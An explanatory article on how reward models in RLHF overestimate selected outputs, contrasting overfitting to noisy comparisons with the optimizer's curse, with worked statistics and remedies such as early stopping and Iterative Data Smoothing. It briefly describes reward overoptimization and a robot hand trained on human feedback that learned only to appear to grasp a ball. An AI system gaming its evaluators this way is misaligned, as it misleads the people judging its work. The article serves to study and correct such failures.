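# The optimizer's curse and reward model overfitting: how to tell them apart and correct each

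## Reward models, selection and the two errors

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each output of an AI system a numerical score. Developers train it on human comparisons between outputs and use its scores to decide which of several answers a user sees, or which behaviors further training will strengthen. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and chatbot developers rely on it heavily.

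The highest-scoring output is often worse than its score. One possible reason is overfitting, where the reward model has learned chance patterns in its training comparisons. Another reason is selection rather than training. The highest of many imperfect scores tends to be too high, even when the scores are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. An inflated score looks the same whichever error produced it, but a fix for one may not correct the other, so it helps to know which is present.

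### From comparisons to scores

Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a chatbot's answer, so Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats preference data as a substitute. To collect this data, a developer has the language model write two or more responses to a prompt, asks a person which is better, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Each judgment records which response the person preferred, but not by how much.

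The usual way to get from verdicts to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and four points 98%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Calling a score "too high" therefore requires a common zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set one by shifting each reward model's scores so that the original language model's outputs scored zero on average. The formula also simplifies human preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it doesn't allow for ties and assumes that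 anyone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C.

To build the model itself, developers usually start from a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and attach a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the parameters to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible. For one comparison the loss is

−log P(the person prefers the response they in fact chose)

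and the training loss is the average over all comparisons. A model that puts the chosen response two points ahead pays 0.13. If it scores the two responses equally it pays 0.69, and if it puts the chosen response two points behind, 2.13. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, minimizing this loss is the same as finding the scores under which the recorded verdicts were most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

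*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) states a theorem that fitted scores converge on the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that the set of options is fixed and the options are compared in fixed proportions by people who choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. In practice, however, training sets are finite and people's choices only roughly fit the formula.

### Two ways to use a score

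The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which is called the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and over many steps the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

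Either way, the outputs people end up with are no longer the ones the original policy would have written. The standard measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, we sample outputs from the new policy, divide each output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the policies are identical, and log 2, about 0.69, if every output the new policy produces is twice as likely as it was before.

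Developers often subtract a penalty from the score in proportion to the KL divergence, to keep the policy near its starting point. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's old probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β = 1, if a response scores two points above another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 7.4, even if those two points are an error.

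For best-of-n there is a formula. Rank every response the policy could write by its score, and let u be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. An ordinary draw lands anywhere in that range with equal probability. The best of n draws lands near the top, with density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives it. For n = 4 this is 0.64 and for n = 1,000 about 5.9. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, which is still only about 10.

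Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which doubles its probability. The true divergence therefore never exceeds 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice, as with long pieces of text.

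KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence for the same amount of optimization. They also found overoptimization with both methods, where the score kept rising while true value levelled off or fell.

### What a score gets wrong

Write the score of an output as its true value plus an error:

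score = true value + error

True value is what the score is meant to estimate. In experiments it comes from fresh human judgement or, as in the work of Gao and colleagues, from a large "gold" reward model used in place of human judges.

A reward model's error on a given output has two parts, noise and systematic error. Suppose the developer collected all the comparisons again, from the same sort of people on the same sort of prompts, and trained the same kind of model on them. Noise is the part of the error that would change. It comes from things like a labeller misreading a response, or an odd phrase that occurred in only one comparison and happened to be in the winning response. Systematic error is the part that would recur in every repeat, such as a bias towards longer responses. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that pick up surface cues which predict the chosen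 response in the data. A model trained on a new batch of the same kind of data would learn the same cues.

More data therefore helps with noise but does little for systematic error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows this in a simulation that controlled both. The experimenters drew the simulated judges' verdicts from a perfect Bradley-Terry model but fitted the scores to distorted descriptions of the behaviour the judges had compared. In their error bound, one term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times the data halves it. The term for the distortion does not depend on the number of comparisons.

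This accounting misses some errors because the human judges make them too. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. If we use fresh human judgements as the true value, and the new judges are fooled in the same way, the apparent grasp counts as a real one and no test with such judges will detect the error.

Researchers have not settled how much each kind of error contributes to failures in practice. Lambert lists several possible causes of the bad behavior of early chat models, including a reward model too limited to fit people's preferences, overfitting during that model's training, and errors in training the policy. He calls it an open research question which of these are responsible.

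### Each failure without the other

A reward model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training comparisons, so that it predicts new comparisons less accurately than the ones it trained on. The optimizer's curse is the expected overestimate of an option chosen because its estimate was the highest. Either error can occur without the other, but they often occur together because overfitting adds noise to the scores and selection favours options whose scores the noise has raised.

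Even a badly overfit reward model doesn't produce an optimizer's curse unless its scores are used to select answers. Suppose a developer trains a reward model for far too long on 2,000 comparisons, and it predicts 98% of those verdicts but only 62% of new ones. The developer uses it only to log scores. The chatbot writes one answer per prompt and sends it whatever its score. The scores will be bad guides to individual answers because the model is overfit, but there is no optimizer's curse because no answer was chosen for its high score.

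Suppose three answers are exactly equal in quality, and a separate panel of judges, imprecise but unbiased, grades each one. The highest of the three grades will be too high on average, by 0.85 of a standard deviation if the errors follow a normal distribution. This isn't overfitting, because nothing has been trained. The numbers come from the first example in Smith and Winkler's article, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

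### Disappointment and regret

The three answers in that example were equally good, so no choice among them could have been bad, and the only error was in the score.

Disappointment is the score of the chosen option minus its true value. Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one. With three answers of equal true value, the expected disappointment is 0.85 and the regret is zero. Ben-Haim uses "regret" for what is called disappointment here, and Smith and Winkler call disappointment with the sign reversed "postdecision surprise".

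If the answers' true values are instead −1, 0 and 1, and the measurement error stays the same, expected disappointment drops to 0.54. This figure comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their article, which had printed figures that were far too low. The best answer now gets the highest grade 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, the chosen answer is at least one point worse than the best, so expected regret rises from zero to at least 0.27 even though expected disappointment falls.

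A correction can reduce regret only if it changes which option wins. Subtracting 0.54 from every winning score in that example makes the reported scores right on average, but the developer still passes over just as many better answers because the same answers win.

Whether to worry about regret or disappointment depends on what the score is for. A chatbot user sees only the answer, not the score, and so has reason to care about regret. But zero regret only means that the user got the best of the answers the model happened to write, which may all have been poor. Someone who uses the winning score to judge how good a system is should worry about disappointment. Researchers also make the mistake of trusting the winning score. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decision-making from a decade of *Management Science*. In all but two, researchers estimated the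 benefit of their chosen policy with a model fitted to the data, a procedure known to overestimate the benefit of the winning policy.

### The older relative: the winner's curse

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described a close relative of the optimizer's curse in 1971. They wanted to explain why oil companies had earned so little on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out the argument. A tract of seabed is worth the same to whichever company wins it. Each company's experts estimate that value, and the estimates are right on average but widely scattered. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the tract tends to go to a company whose experts overestimated its value.

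Using a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of many outputs poses much the same statistical problem as an auction, where many people estimate the value of one item. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats "winner's curse" and "optimizer's curse" as different fields' names for the same problem.

Bidding adds a price, so an overestimate can cost the winner money, and it adds rivals. Thaler distinguishes a severe version of the curse, in which the winner pays more than the tract is worth, from a mild one, in which the tract is only worth less than the winner's experts estimated. Rivals make it hard to know how to respond to the curse, because the more of them there are, the higher a company must bid to win, but also the stronger the reason to think that a winning estimate was too high.

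People handle this badly. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) reports experiments in which bidders with some practice made an average profit of $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four. In groups of six or seven they lost an average of $0.54, whereas fully rational bidders would have made $4.82. They had bid more when they faced more rivals. In an earlier classroom experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson, students bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8.00. The average winning bid was $10.01, even though the students' average estimate was only $5.13.

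Thaler describes a mild version of the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction gains less than expected but may still make a profit. Only this version applies to a developer who picks the best of n outputs, because the developer has no rival bidders and pays no more for an output with a higher score. It is the same as the disappointment in the optimizer's curse, where the chosen option turns out to be worse than estimated.

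## How a reward model comes to fit noise, and how to prevent it

### One unlucky comparison

A reward model can learn the wrong values even from careful judges. Zhu and colleagues show this with three options whose true values are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, but with option 3 only once. They choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so option 1 has a 73% chance of winning any comparison.

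The thousand comparisons give an accurate estimate of the first gap. Option 1 wins about 731 of them, and the gap that makes this result most probable is log(731/269), or 1.0, which is the true gap. Chance typically shifts this estimate by only about 0.07.

For the second gap there is a single verdict, and with probability 0.27 it favours option 3. If the model then gives option 3 a lead of g points, the loss on that verdict is

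log(1 + e^−g)

The loss is 0.31 when option 3 leads by 1 point and 0.007 when it leads by 5, and it keeps falling as the lead grows. Option 3 appears in no other comparison that could lower its score, so the best-fitting lead is infinite.

If option 1 wins the single comparison, as it usually does, its fitted lead is infinite too, although its true lead is one point. Suppose training stops when the winner's lead reaches 10 points. On new comparisons of this pair, the true scores would give an average loss of 0.58, and equal scores would give 0.69. The fitted scores would give 2.7 if option 1 won the training comparison and 7.3 if option 3 did, so either way the model predicts worse than one that has learned nothing about the pair and scores both options equally.

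A reward model can overfit even when the dataset is large. For any number of comparisons above 500, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-option problem in which the loss on new comparisons has at least a 9% chance of being arbitrarily large.

A real reward model is a neural network that computes scores from features many responses share, rather than storing a separate score for each response. Each comparison therefore also helps determine the scores of similar responses. The counterpart of option 3 is a rare kind of response, such as an answer in a language that few training prompts used.

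### The symptom during training

To detect overfitting, developers hold some comparisons out of training and track the loss on them. During the first pass through the data, or epoch, every comparison is new to the model, so training loss and held-out loss fall together. From the second pass on, the model can lower its training loss by memorizing verdicts, which doesn't lower held-out loss.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that training the reward model for several epochs quickly overfit it and clearly worsened its held-out loss, so OpenAI trained it for one epoch. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes the same pattern on a public dataset from Anthropic. Training and held-out accuracy both rose during the first epoch, but only training accuracy kept improving after that.

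One epoch became standard practice, but more recent work treats it as a rule of thumb. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that eight of their eighteen best reward models had trained for two epochs, and that extra epochs did not in themselves make a model worse to optimize against. Because those eighteen were selected through a search over learning rates, epochs and random seeds, the result shows only that two epochs can work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses two epochs when training a small set of added parameters and one when training the whole network.

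Held-out loss can also miss errors on rarely compared options. If the held-out comparisons come in the same proportions as the training ones, only about one in a thousand will involve option 3. Even a 10-point lead for the wrong option then raises the average held-out loss by just 0.007. In their experiment with problems of this kind, Zhu and colleagues averaged the loss over all pairs of options, which makes errors on rare pairs visible.

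### Better data

More comparisons reduce noise, but slowly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that each doubling of the training data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1%. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the true value gained by optimizing against a reward model grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

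Where the new comparisons go matters more than how many there are. Another thousand in the same proportions would add only about one comparison of the pair that needs them. Moving ten comparisons from the first pair to the second would hardly affect the first pair's gap, and would leave only a 3% chance that every verdict on the second pair goes the same way, which would make that pair's gap infinite.

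Nobody can list every response a language model could give, so developers have to search for the places where the reward model has little training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this by testing their reward model on comparisons that people had carefully verified. For each comparison the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar ones from a large unverified pool and had language models relabel them. When the model was right, they retrieved fewer if it was more confident.

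This takes expensive human work. Verdicts from judges who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when judges had written guidelines, search engines and other tools. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve on the starting model.

Adding data with uneven coverage can even make a reward model less accurate. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) trained reward models to recognize when a video-game character had reached the correct one of several jump pads. One model, built on a random encoder, fell to about 20% accuracy for one pad as it was trained on more comparisons. Of the successful routes to that pad, 84% began at the same place, so the model probably learned to favour short routes from there, which is a systematic error rather than noise.

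Another way to spend the budget is to ask several judges about the same pair. If each judge independently picks the worse option 27% of the time, a majority vote of three judges does so 18% of the time, and a majority vote of five does so 12% of the time. But five verdicts on one pair cost as much as one verdict on each of five pairs, and developers usually choose to cover more pairs. The MultiPref dataset, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, is an exception, with four verdicts on each of 10,461 pairs.

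A developer who collects repeated verdicts should train on each of them, not just on the majority's choice. The majority's choice is again a single win, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Three separate verdicts will disagree 59% of the time, and then the gap is finite. Ties would also help, because they are direct evidence that a gap is small. They made up 26% of the verdicts in MultiPref, but *ResponseRank* left them out of its experiments.

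Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic error-detection tool on five public datasets, and it flagged 1.4% of the labels in one and 48% in another. These are only suspected errors. If 48% of the labels in the second dataset were wrong, they would be barely more accurate than chance.

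Random mistakes spread evenly over a large dataset mostly cancel out. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing half the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered a reward model's average benchmark accuracy only from 84% to 76%. This fits the three-option example, where 269 upsets among a thousand comparisons did no harm, but an upset did serious harm when there was only one comparison.

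### Fitting the data less closely

**Early stopping** ends training before the model has fitted the comparisons as closely as it can. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which holds out a tenth of the comparisons and keeps the version of the model with the lowest loss on that tenth. This leaves fewer comparisons for training.

Zhu and colleagues explain why stopping early can work. If all options start with equal scores, then after one training step each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the unlucky version of the example, wins minus losses come to about 461 for option 1, 1 for option 3, and about −462 for option 2, so option 1 now ranks first even though it lost to option 3.

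But these scores partly measure how often an option appeared, so option 3 scores far above option 2, although the two are equally good. An excellent option that judges saw only once could not score higher than a single win allows.

**A penalty on large weights** keeps scores from growing without limit. The usual form, weight decay, adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) notes that this amounts to assuming the parameters come from a normal distribution centred on zero.

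In this example, the three scores are the parameters, and the penalty is added to the total loss over all 1,001 comparisons. With λ = 0.1, option 3's undeserved lead shrinks from infinity to 1.7 points, but option 3 still ranks first. With λ = 3, option 1 leads option 3 by 0.2 points, while the gap between options 1 and 2 shrinks only from 1.0 to 0.99. The penalty has an effect mainly where there is little data. It would lower option 3's score just as much if option 3 really were the best, and the developer has few comparisons to use in choosing the right λ.

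Pulling the parameters toward zero can also erase some of what the underlying language model learned in pretraining, so *Would I Lie To You?* pulls them toward their pretrained values instead.

**Soft labels** replace the certainty that the recorded winner is better with a probability. The simplest version, label smoothing, trains the model to give every recorded winner a probability of winning of, say, 0.9. *GRAM* (2025) shows that its variant is equivalent to fitting the Bradley-Terry formula with an added penalty. In the example, option 3's lead becomes finite (log 9, or 2.2 points) but is still in the wrong direction. The well-measured gap between options 1 and 2 shrinks to 0.78, a larger drop than under the weight penalty.

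Smoothing has nevertheless helped in practice. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) trained a reward model for music on machine-made labels and then on human ones. Smoothing the machine-made labels raised its final accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8% on musical quality, and from 71.0% to 74.0% on how well the music matched the request. It also made the stopping point matter less, although training was still stopped after 1.5 epochs.

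**Noise correction** takes the opposite approach. If a known fraction ε of labels has been flipped at random, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a loss that cancels their effect on average:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded verdict − ε × loss on the reversed verdict] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.1, the two losses have weights of 1.125 and −0.125. With ε = 0.45, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, which greatly magnifies chance differences, and at 0.5 the formula is undefined. For an option that appears only once, the correction makes overfitting worse, because the ordinary loss flattens near zero as the option's lead grows, while the corrected loss falls without limit.

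The formula also assumes the same error rate for every pair. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that this is false for human preferences, since some pairs are much harder to judge than others, and uses a small set of clean labels to help correct the rest.

Pan and colleagues instead have the training algorithm ignore a chosen fraction of the labels, those that disagree most with the model's scores for similar responses. When they trained on deliberately corrupted labels, this cut the mean squared error on clean test data from 0.083 to 0.063 on one dataset and from 0.089 to 0.057 on another. The developer has to guess what fraction to ignore, and the method needs more computation than ordinary training. It may also discard correct labels for unusual responses, and it can't detect an error that many similar labels share.

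### Iterative Data Smoothing

Label smoothing softens every verdict equally, whether a pair has one comparison or a thousand. Zhu and colleagues designed Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS) to soften mainly the rare ones. It works as follows:

1. Start with the recorded verdicts as labels, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
2. Train the reward model for one epoch on the current labels.
3. Use the updated model to predict the probability of each verdict.
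4. Replace each label with (1 − β) × the old label + β × the predicted probability.
5. Return to step 2 with the new labels.

With β = 0.7, for example, a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.6 give a new label of 0.72.

The method depends on how fast the scores change relative to the labels. Labels move toward the model's predictions at a rate set by β. A pair's scores move at a rate set by the learning rate, α, times the pair's share of the data. In the first experiment, α was 0.01 and β was 0.001. For a pair that makes up nearly all the data, the scores move about ten times faster than the labels, so they fit the observed verdicts before the labels have changed much. For a pair that appears once in 60 comparisons, the labels move six times faster than the scores, so the label drifts toward the model's initial prediction of 50% and the scores hardly move.

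In the three-option example, this leaves option 3 roughly where it started, halfway between the other two, so option 1 correctly ranks first. But as with early stopping, a rare option that deserved a high score would not get one.

IDS has to be stopped at the right time. Zhu and colleagues prove that if it runs until neither scores nor labels change, all the scores end up equal and the model loses everything it learned. They also tried a version that could settle at the true scores, but it overfitted and did worse in practice.

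The first experiment was a bandit problem, a choice among fixed options of unknown value, with 10 or 20 options and 60 comparisons. Ordinary training overfitted, and so did a method that subtracts a margin of uncertainty from each score. With IDS, the loss on new comparisons fell and then leveled off. When the experimenters optimized a policy against each set of scores, only the IDS scores led to the best option. However, they ran this test with a single random seed and acknowledge that the outcome depends heavily on which comparisons are sampled.

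The second experiment used neural networks. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true values and labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, which had 125 million to 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the held-out loss of IDS kept falling. The experimenters then trained a policy against each reward model. The policy's true value began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary model but kept rising with the IDS model. Early stopping contributed to these results, because the experimenters found it helpful to return to the best version of the model at the end of each epoch.

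### One root cause or two?

Zhu and colleagues attribute both overfitting and overoptimization to the failure of the usual loss on data with uneven coverage. Their example supports this for overfitting, because the infinite gap ruins predictions about options 1 and 3 whichever of them won the single comparison, even if nobody uses the scores to choose anything.

Overfitting leads to a bad choice only if the single comparison went the wrong way, which happens 27% of the time, and someone then picks the option with the highest score. In the other 73% of cases the model is also badly overfit, but the highest-scoring option is the best one. Expected regret is therefore 0.27.

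If we replace option 3 with ten options, each worth 0 and each compared with option 1 once, the chance that at least one of them beats option 1 is 96%. Whenever that happens, a worthless option gets the highest score. Picking the highest score therefore finds the best option only 4% of the time, compared with 8% if we picked one of the twelve options at random. The model fits each new option exactly as badly as it fitted option 3, so the extra harm comes from choosing the maximum among more candidates.

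The neural-network experiment also suggests that overfitting was not the only problem. For both methods, the experimenters optimized against the version of the reward model with the lowest held-out loss. Ordinary training therefore already benefited from early stopping, but it still led to overoptimization. On a second dataset, of text summaries, ordinary training lost little accuracy on new comparisons, but its policies were still significantly worse than those from IDS.

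*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found a similar mismatch among small reward models trained on noiseless labels. The model with the highest held-out loss was not overoptimized, but others with lower losses were. The losses differed only slightly, so this is weak evidence. But *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a mismatch can arise. A reward model can have a low average error on its data and still lead to large regret, mainly because optimization moves the policy toward outputs that were rare in the data.

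Uneven coverage is part of that explanation because it determines which outputs have unreliable scores. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the preference data may also contribute. If coverage were even, with a thousand comparisons for every pair, each fitted gap would still be off by about 0.07, and the highest score would still tend to belong to an option whose error was in its favour.

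## How choosing the highest score inflates it

Companies had this problem in their investment decisions long before anyone trained a reward model. Pruitt and Gitman surveyed financial officers at Fortune 500 companies in 1987, and 80% thought that investment proposals overstated future revenue. Of these, 37% thought the overstatement was intentional and 36% blamed inexperience. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) recounts the survey and explains how overstatement can arise without either cause. Even if honest and competent staff err equally often in both directions, the project that looks most profitable probably does so partly because of an error in its favour.

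Brown (1974) and Smidt (1979) had already noted that the projects companies adopt will look overestimated, because companies reject those with low estimates. The term "postdecision surprise", which Smith and Winkler later adopted, comes from Harrison and March's 1984 paper *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*.

"The Optimizer's Curse", in the pages that Ben-Haim reprints, defines an option's true value as what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. A company might instead pay consultants $50,000 for an estimate. It usually doesn't learn the true value even after carrying out the project, because it sees only one outcome, which also depends on luck. A single bad outcome is therefore weak evidence of the curse, which concerns the average over many decisions.

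The financial officers' explanations may account for only a small part of such disappointments. In *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) built statistical models to separate systematic bias in estimates from the effect of selection. For 5,610 transport infrastructure projects whose costs exceeded estimates by a total of $2.77 billion, they attributed only about 24% of the overrun to systematic bias. This estimate depends on their models, which must do without realized values for unselected projects.

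### Why unbiased scores still disappoint

Suppose a reward model's scores are unbiased, so that each option's error averages zero. Let W be the option with the highest score (the winner) and B the option with the highest true value (the best). They may be the same option. Then

score(W) − true value(W) ≥ score(W) − true value(B) ≥ score(B) − true value(B)

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than B, and the second because no option has a higher score than W. The left side is the disappointment. The right side is B's error, which averages zero because the true values alone determine which option is B. Expected disappointment therefore can't be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the same proof and adds that expected disappointment is zero only if the best option is certain to get the highest score.

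We can also write the disappointment as an exact sum. It equals the regret, plus W's lead over B in score, plus B's error. Since B's error averages zero,

expected disappointment = expected regret + W's expected lead over B in score

Neither term on the right can be negative, so an unbiased reward model that causes little disappointment also causes little regret. But little regret doesn't guarantee little disappointment. When all the options are equally good, regret is zero and the disappointment comes entirely from the lead in score.

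Although the errors needn't be normal, independent or equal in size, the proof requires the best option's error to average zero. Not every reward model meets this condition. If a model scores every response halfway between its true value and the average, it underrates the best response, and an above-average winner is better than its score. Smith and Winkler's proposed correction deliberately moves estimates toward an average, by an amount that depends on how unreliable they are.

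### Three options

In Smith and Winkler's example of three equally good options, 0.85 is the expected maximum of three normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation one.

The case of two options is easy to work out by hand. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. For two standard normal errors, the average is zero in expectation and the distance averages 1.13, so the larger error averages 0.56. For n options, let F(v) be the chance that one error falls below v. The chance that all n fall below it is F(v)^n, and numerical integration then gives the expected maximum:

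| Number of options | Expected maximum of standard normal errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler then spaced the three true values apart, at −Δ, 0 and Δ, and left the errors unchanged. The table below compares the disappointment figures in their 2006 article with the corrected ones they published after Tim Nieman alerted them to the mistake. The regret column is the corrected figure minus the original one, and the case of Δ = 1 shows why.

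| Spacing Δ | Disappointment as printed | Disappointment, corrected | Expected regret | Chance that the best option wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 92% |

At a spacing of 1.0, the winning estimate averages 1.22. The best option is worth 1, but the chosen option is worth only 0.68 on average, because the best option sometimes loses. The average disappointment is therefore 1.22 − 0.68 = 0.54, but the printed figure is 0.22, which is 1.22 − 1. Smith and Winkler say only that their simulation had an error, but the printed figures match what a simulation would produce if it subtracted the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one. That calculation includes the winner's average lead in score over the best option (0.22) but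 omits the regret, which is the average value lost by sometimes choosing a worse option (0.32).

Disappointment falls steadily as the options move apart, while regret rises until the spacing reaches about 0.8 and then falls. Wider spacing increases the loss from each mistake but makes mistakes less common, and beyond 0.8 the
second effect is larger.

### A formula for the overestimate

In best-of-n the true values aren't fixed in advance, because a language model writes a new set of responses to each prompt. Suppose that the true values of its responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and that the reward model adds independent normal errors of equal spread. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true value:

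reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

A response can score high because it is good or because its error is positive, and a high score makes both more likely. With normal distributions, the expected true value of a response with a given score is

average + reliability × (score − average)

Rasmusen uses the same formula for investment projects. Suppose a firm's possible projects are worth 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and each is measured with an error whose standard deviation is also 15. Reliability is then one half. A project measured at 110 looks 20 points better than average, but its expected value is only 100. A second, independent measurement would also average 100. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* compares this with the *Sports Illustrated* cover jinx, the belief that athletes do worse after appearing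 on the magazine's cover. Athletes usually appear there after an exceptional run, which is partly due to luck.

The expected disappointment at a given score is therefore (1 − reliability) × (score − average). Learning that the response also won doesn't change this, because the other responses' scores carry no further information about its quality. The only remaining quantity is the average winning score. The highest of n scores lies above the average by the standard deviation of the scores times the expected maximum in the first table, which gives

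expected disappointment = (1 − reliability) × standard deviation of scores × expected maximum of n standard normals

Arbuzov (2026) derives this formula in *Decision System Engineering* and applies it to best-of-n. When all the options are equally good, their scores differ only because of errors, so reliability is zero. With three such options, the formula gives Smith and Winkler's 0.85.

Suppose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Reliability is then one half, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. With four responses, the winning score averages 1.46 above the mean, of which 0.73 is true value and 0.73 is error. With 16 responses, it averages 2.50 above the mean, and half of that is again error. The user gets a better answer from 16 responses than from four, even though the score overstates its quality by more. Expected regret also rises, from 0.30 to 0.52,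 because the best of 16 responses is better than the best of four and the reward model often scores another response higher.

Averaging over prompts does not remove the overestimate. Each prompt's winning score is too high in expectation, so the average winning score over a thousand prompts is too high by the same amount, though it varies less. In 2007, Rogard, Gelman and Lu found the equivalent bias in decision trees, where an analyst picks the better-looking of two options at each of several branches and then averages the estimates for those picks.

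### The number of options and the spread of true values

The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of options. Going from four options to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations, and even at n = 60,000, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried, the expected maximum is only about 4.3 standard deviations. Only different responses count as separate options. If a language model writes 16 responses to a simple question but they contain only four distinct answers, the reward model gives identical answers identical scores, so the overestimate is the same as for the best of four.

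When the errors stay the same, a wider spread of true values reduces disappointment because the choice of response depends more on differences in quality. With 16 responses and errors that have a standard deviation of 1, expected disappointment is 1.77 if the responses are equally good, 1.25 if their true values have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.56 if that standard deviation is 3.

Reliability thus depends on the responses as well as the reward model. The same model may be reliable for a mathematics question that half the responses get wrong, but nearly useless for choosing among ten polite, correct answers to an easy question.

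Filtering responses before the final choice makes the final scores less reliable, because the remaining responses are more alike in quality. Arbuzov calculates the effect for peer review, starting from two reviewers whose scores have a correlation of 0.34. If an equally noisy third reviewer first removes all but the top 10% of proposals, two new reviewers who are just as careful will give the remaining proposals scores with a correlation of only 0.27. If the average of three reviews is the filter instead, the correlation drops to 0.20. A developer who discards weak responses with one reward model and then chooses with a second should expect the second to be less reliable than it was on the unfiltered responses.

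People also fail to allow for these effects. In the four studies of *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose. Their optimism was greater when the options' true values were closer together or more uncertain, and when there were more options, as the formula predicts. The article distinguishes this from motivated reasoning, in which people overrate a choice to justify it, because the overestimate exists before they choose.

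### When some scores are noisier than others

The formula assumes that the reward model is equally accurate on every response. If its accuracy varies, the highest-scoring response will tend to be one of those it scores least accurately.

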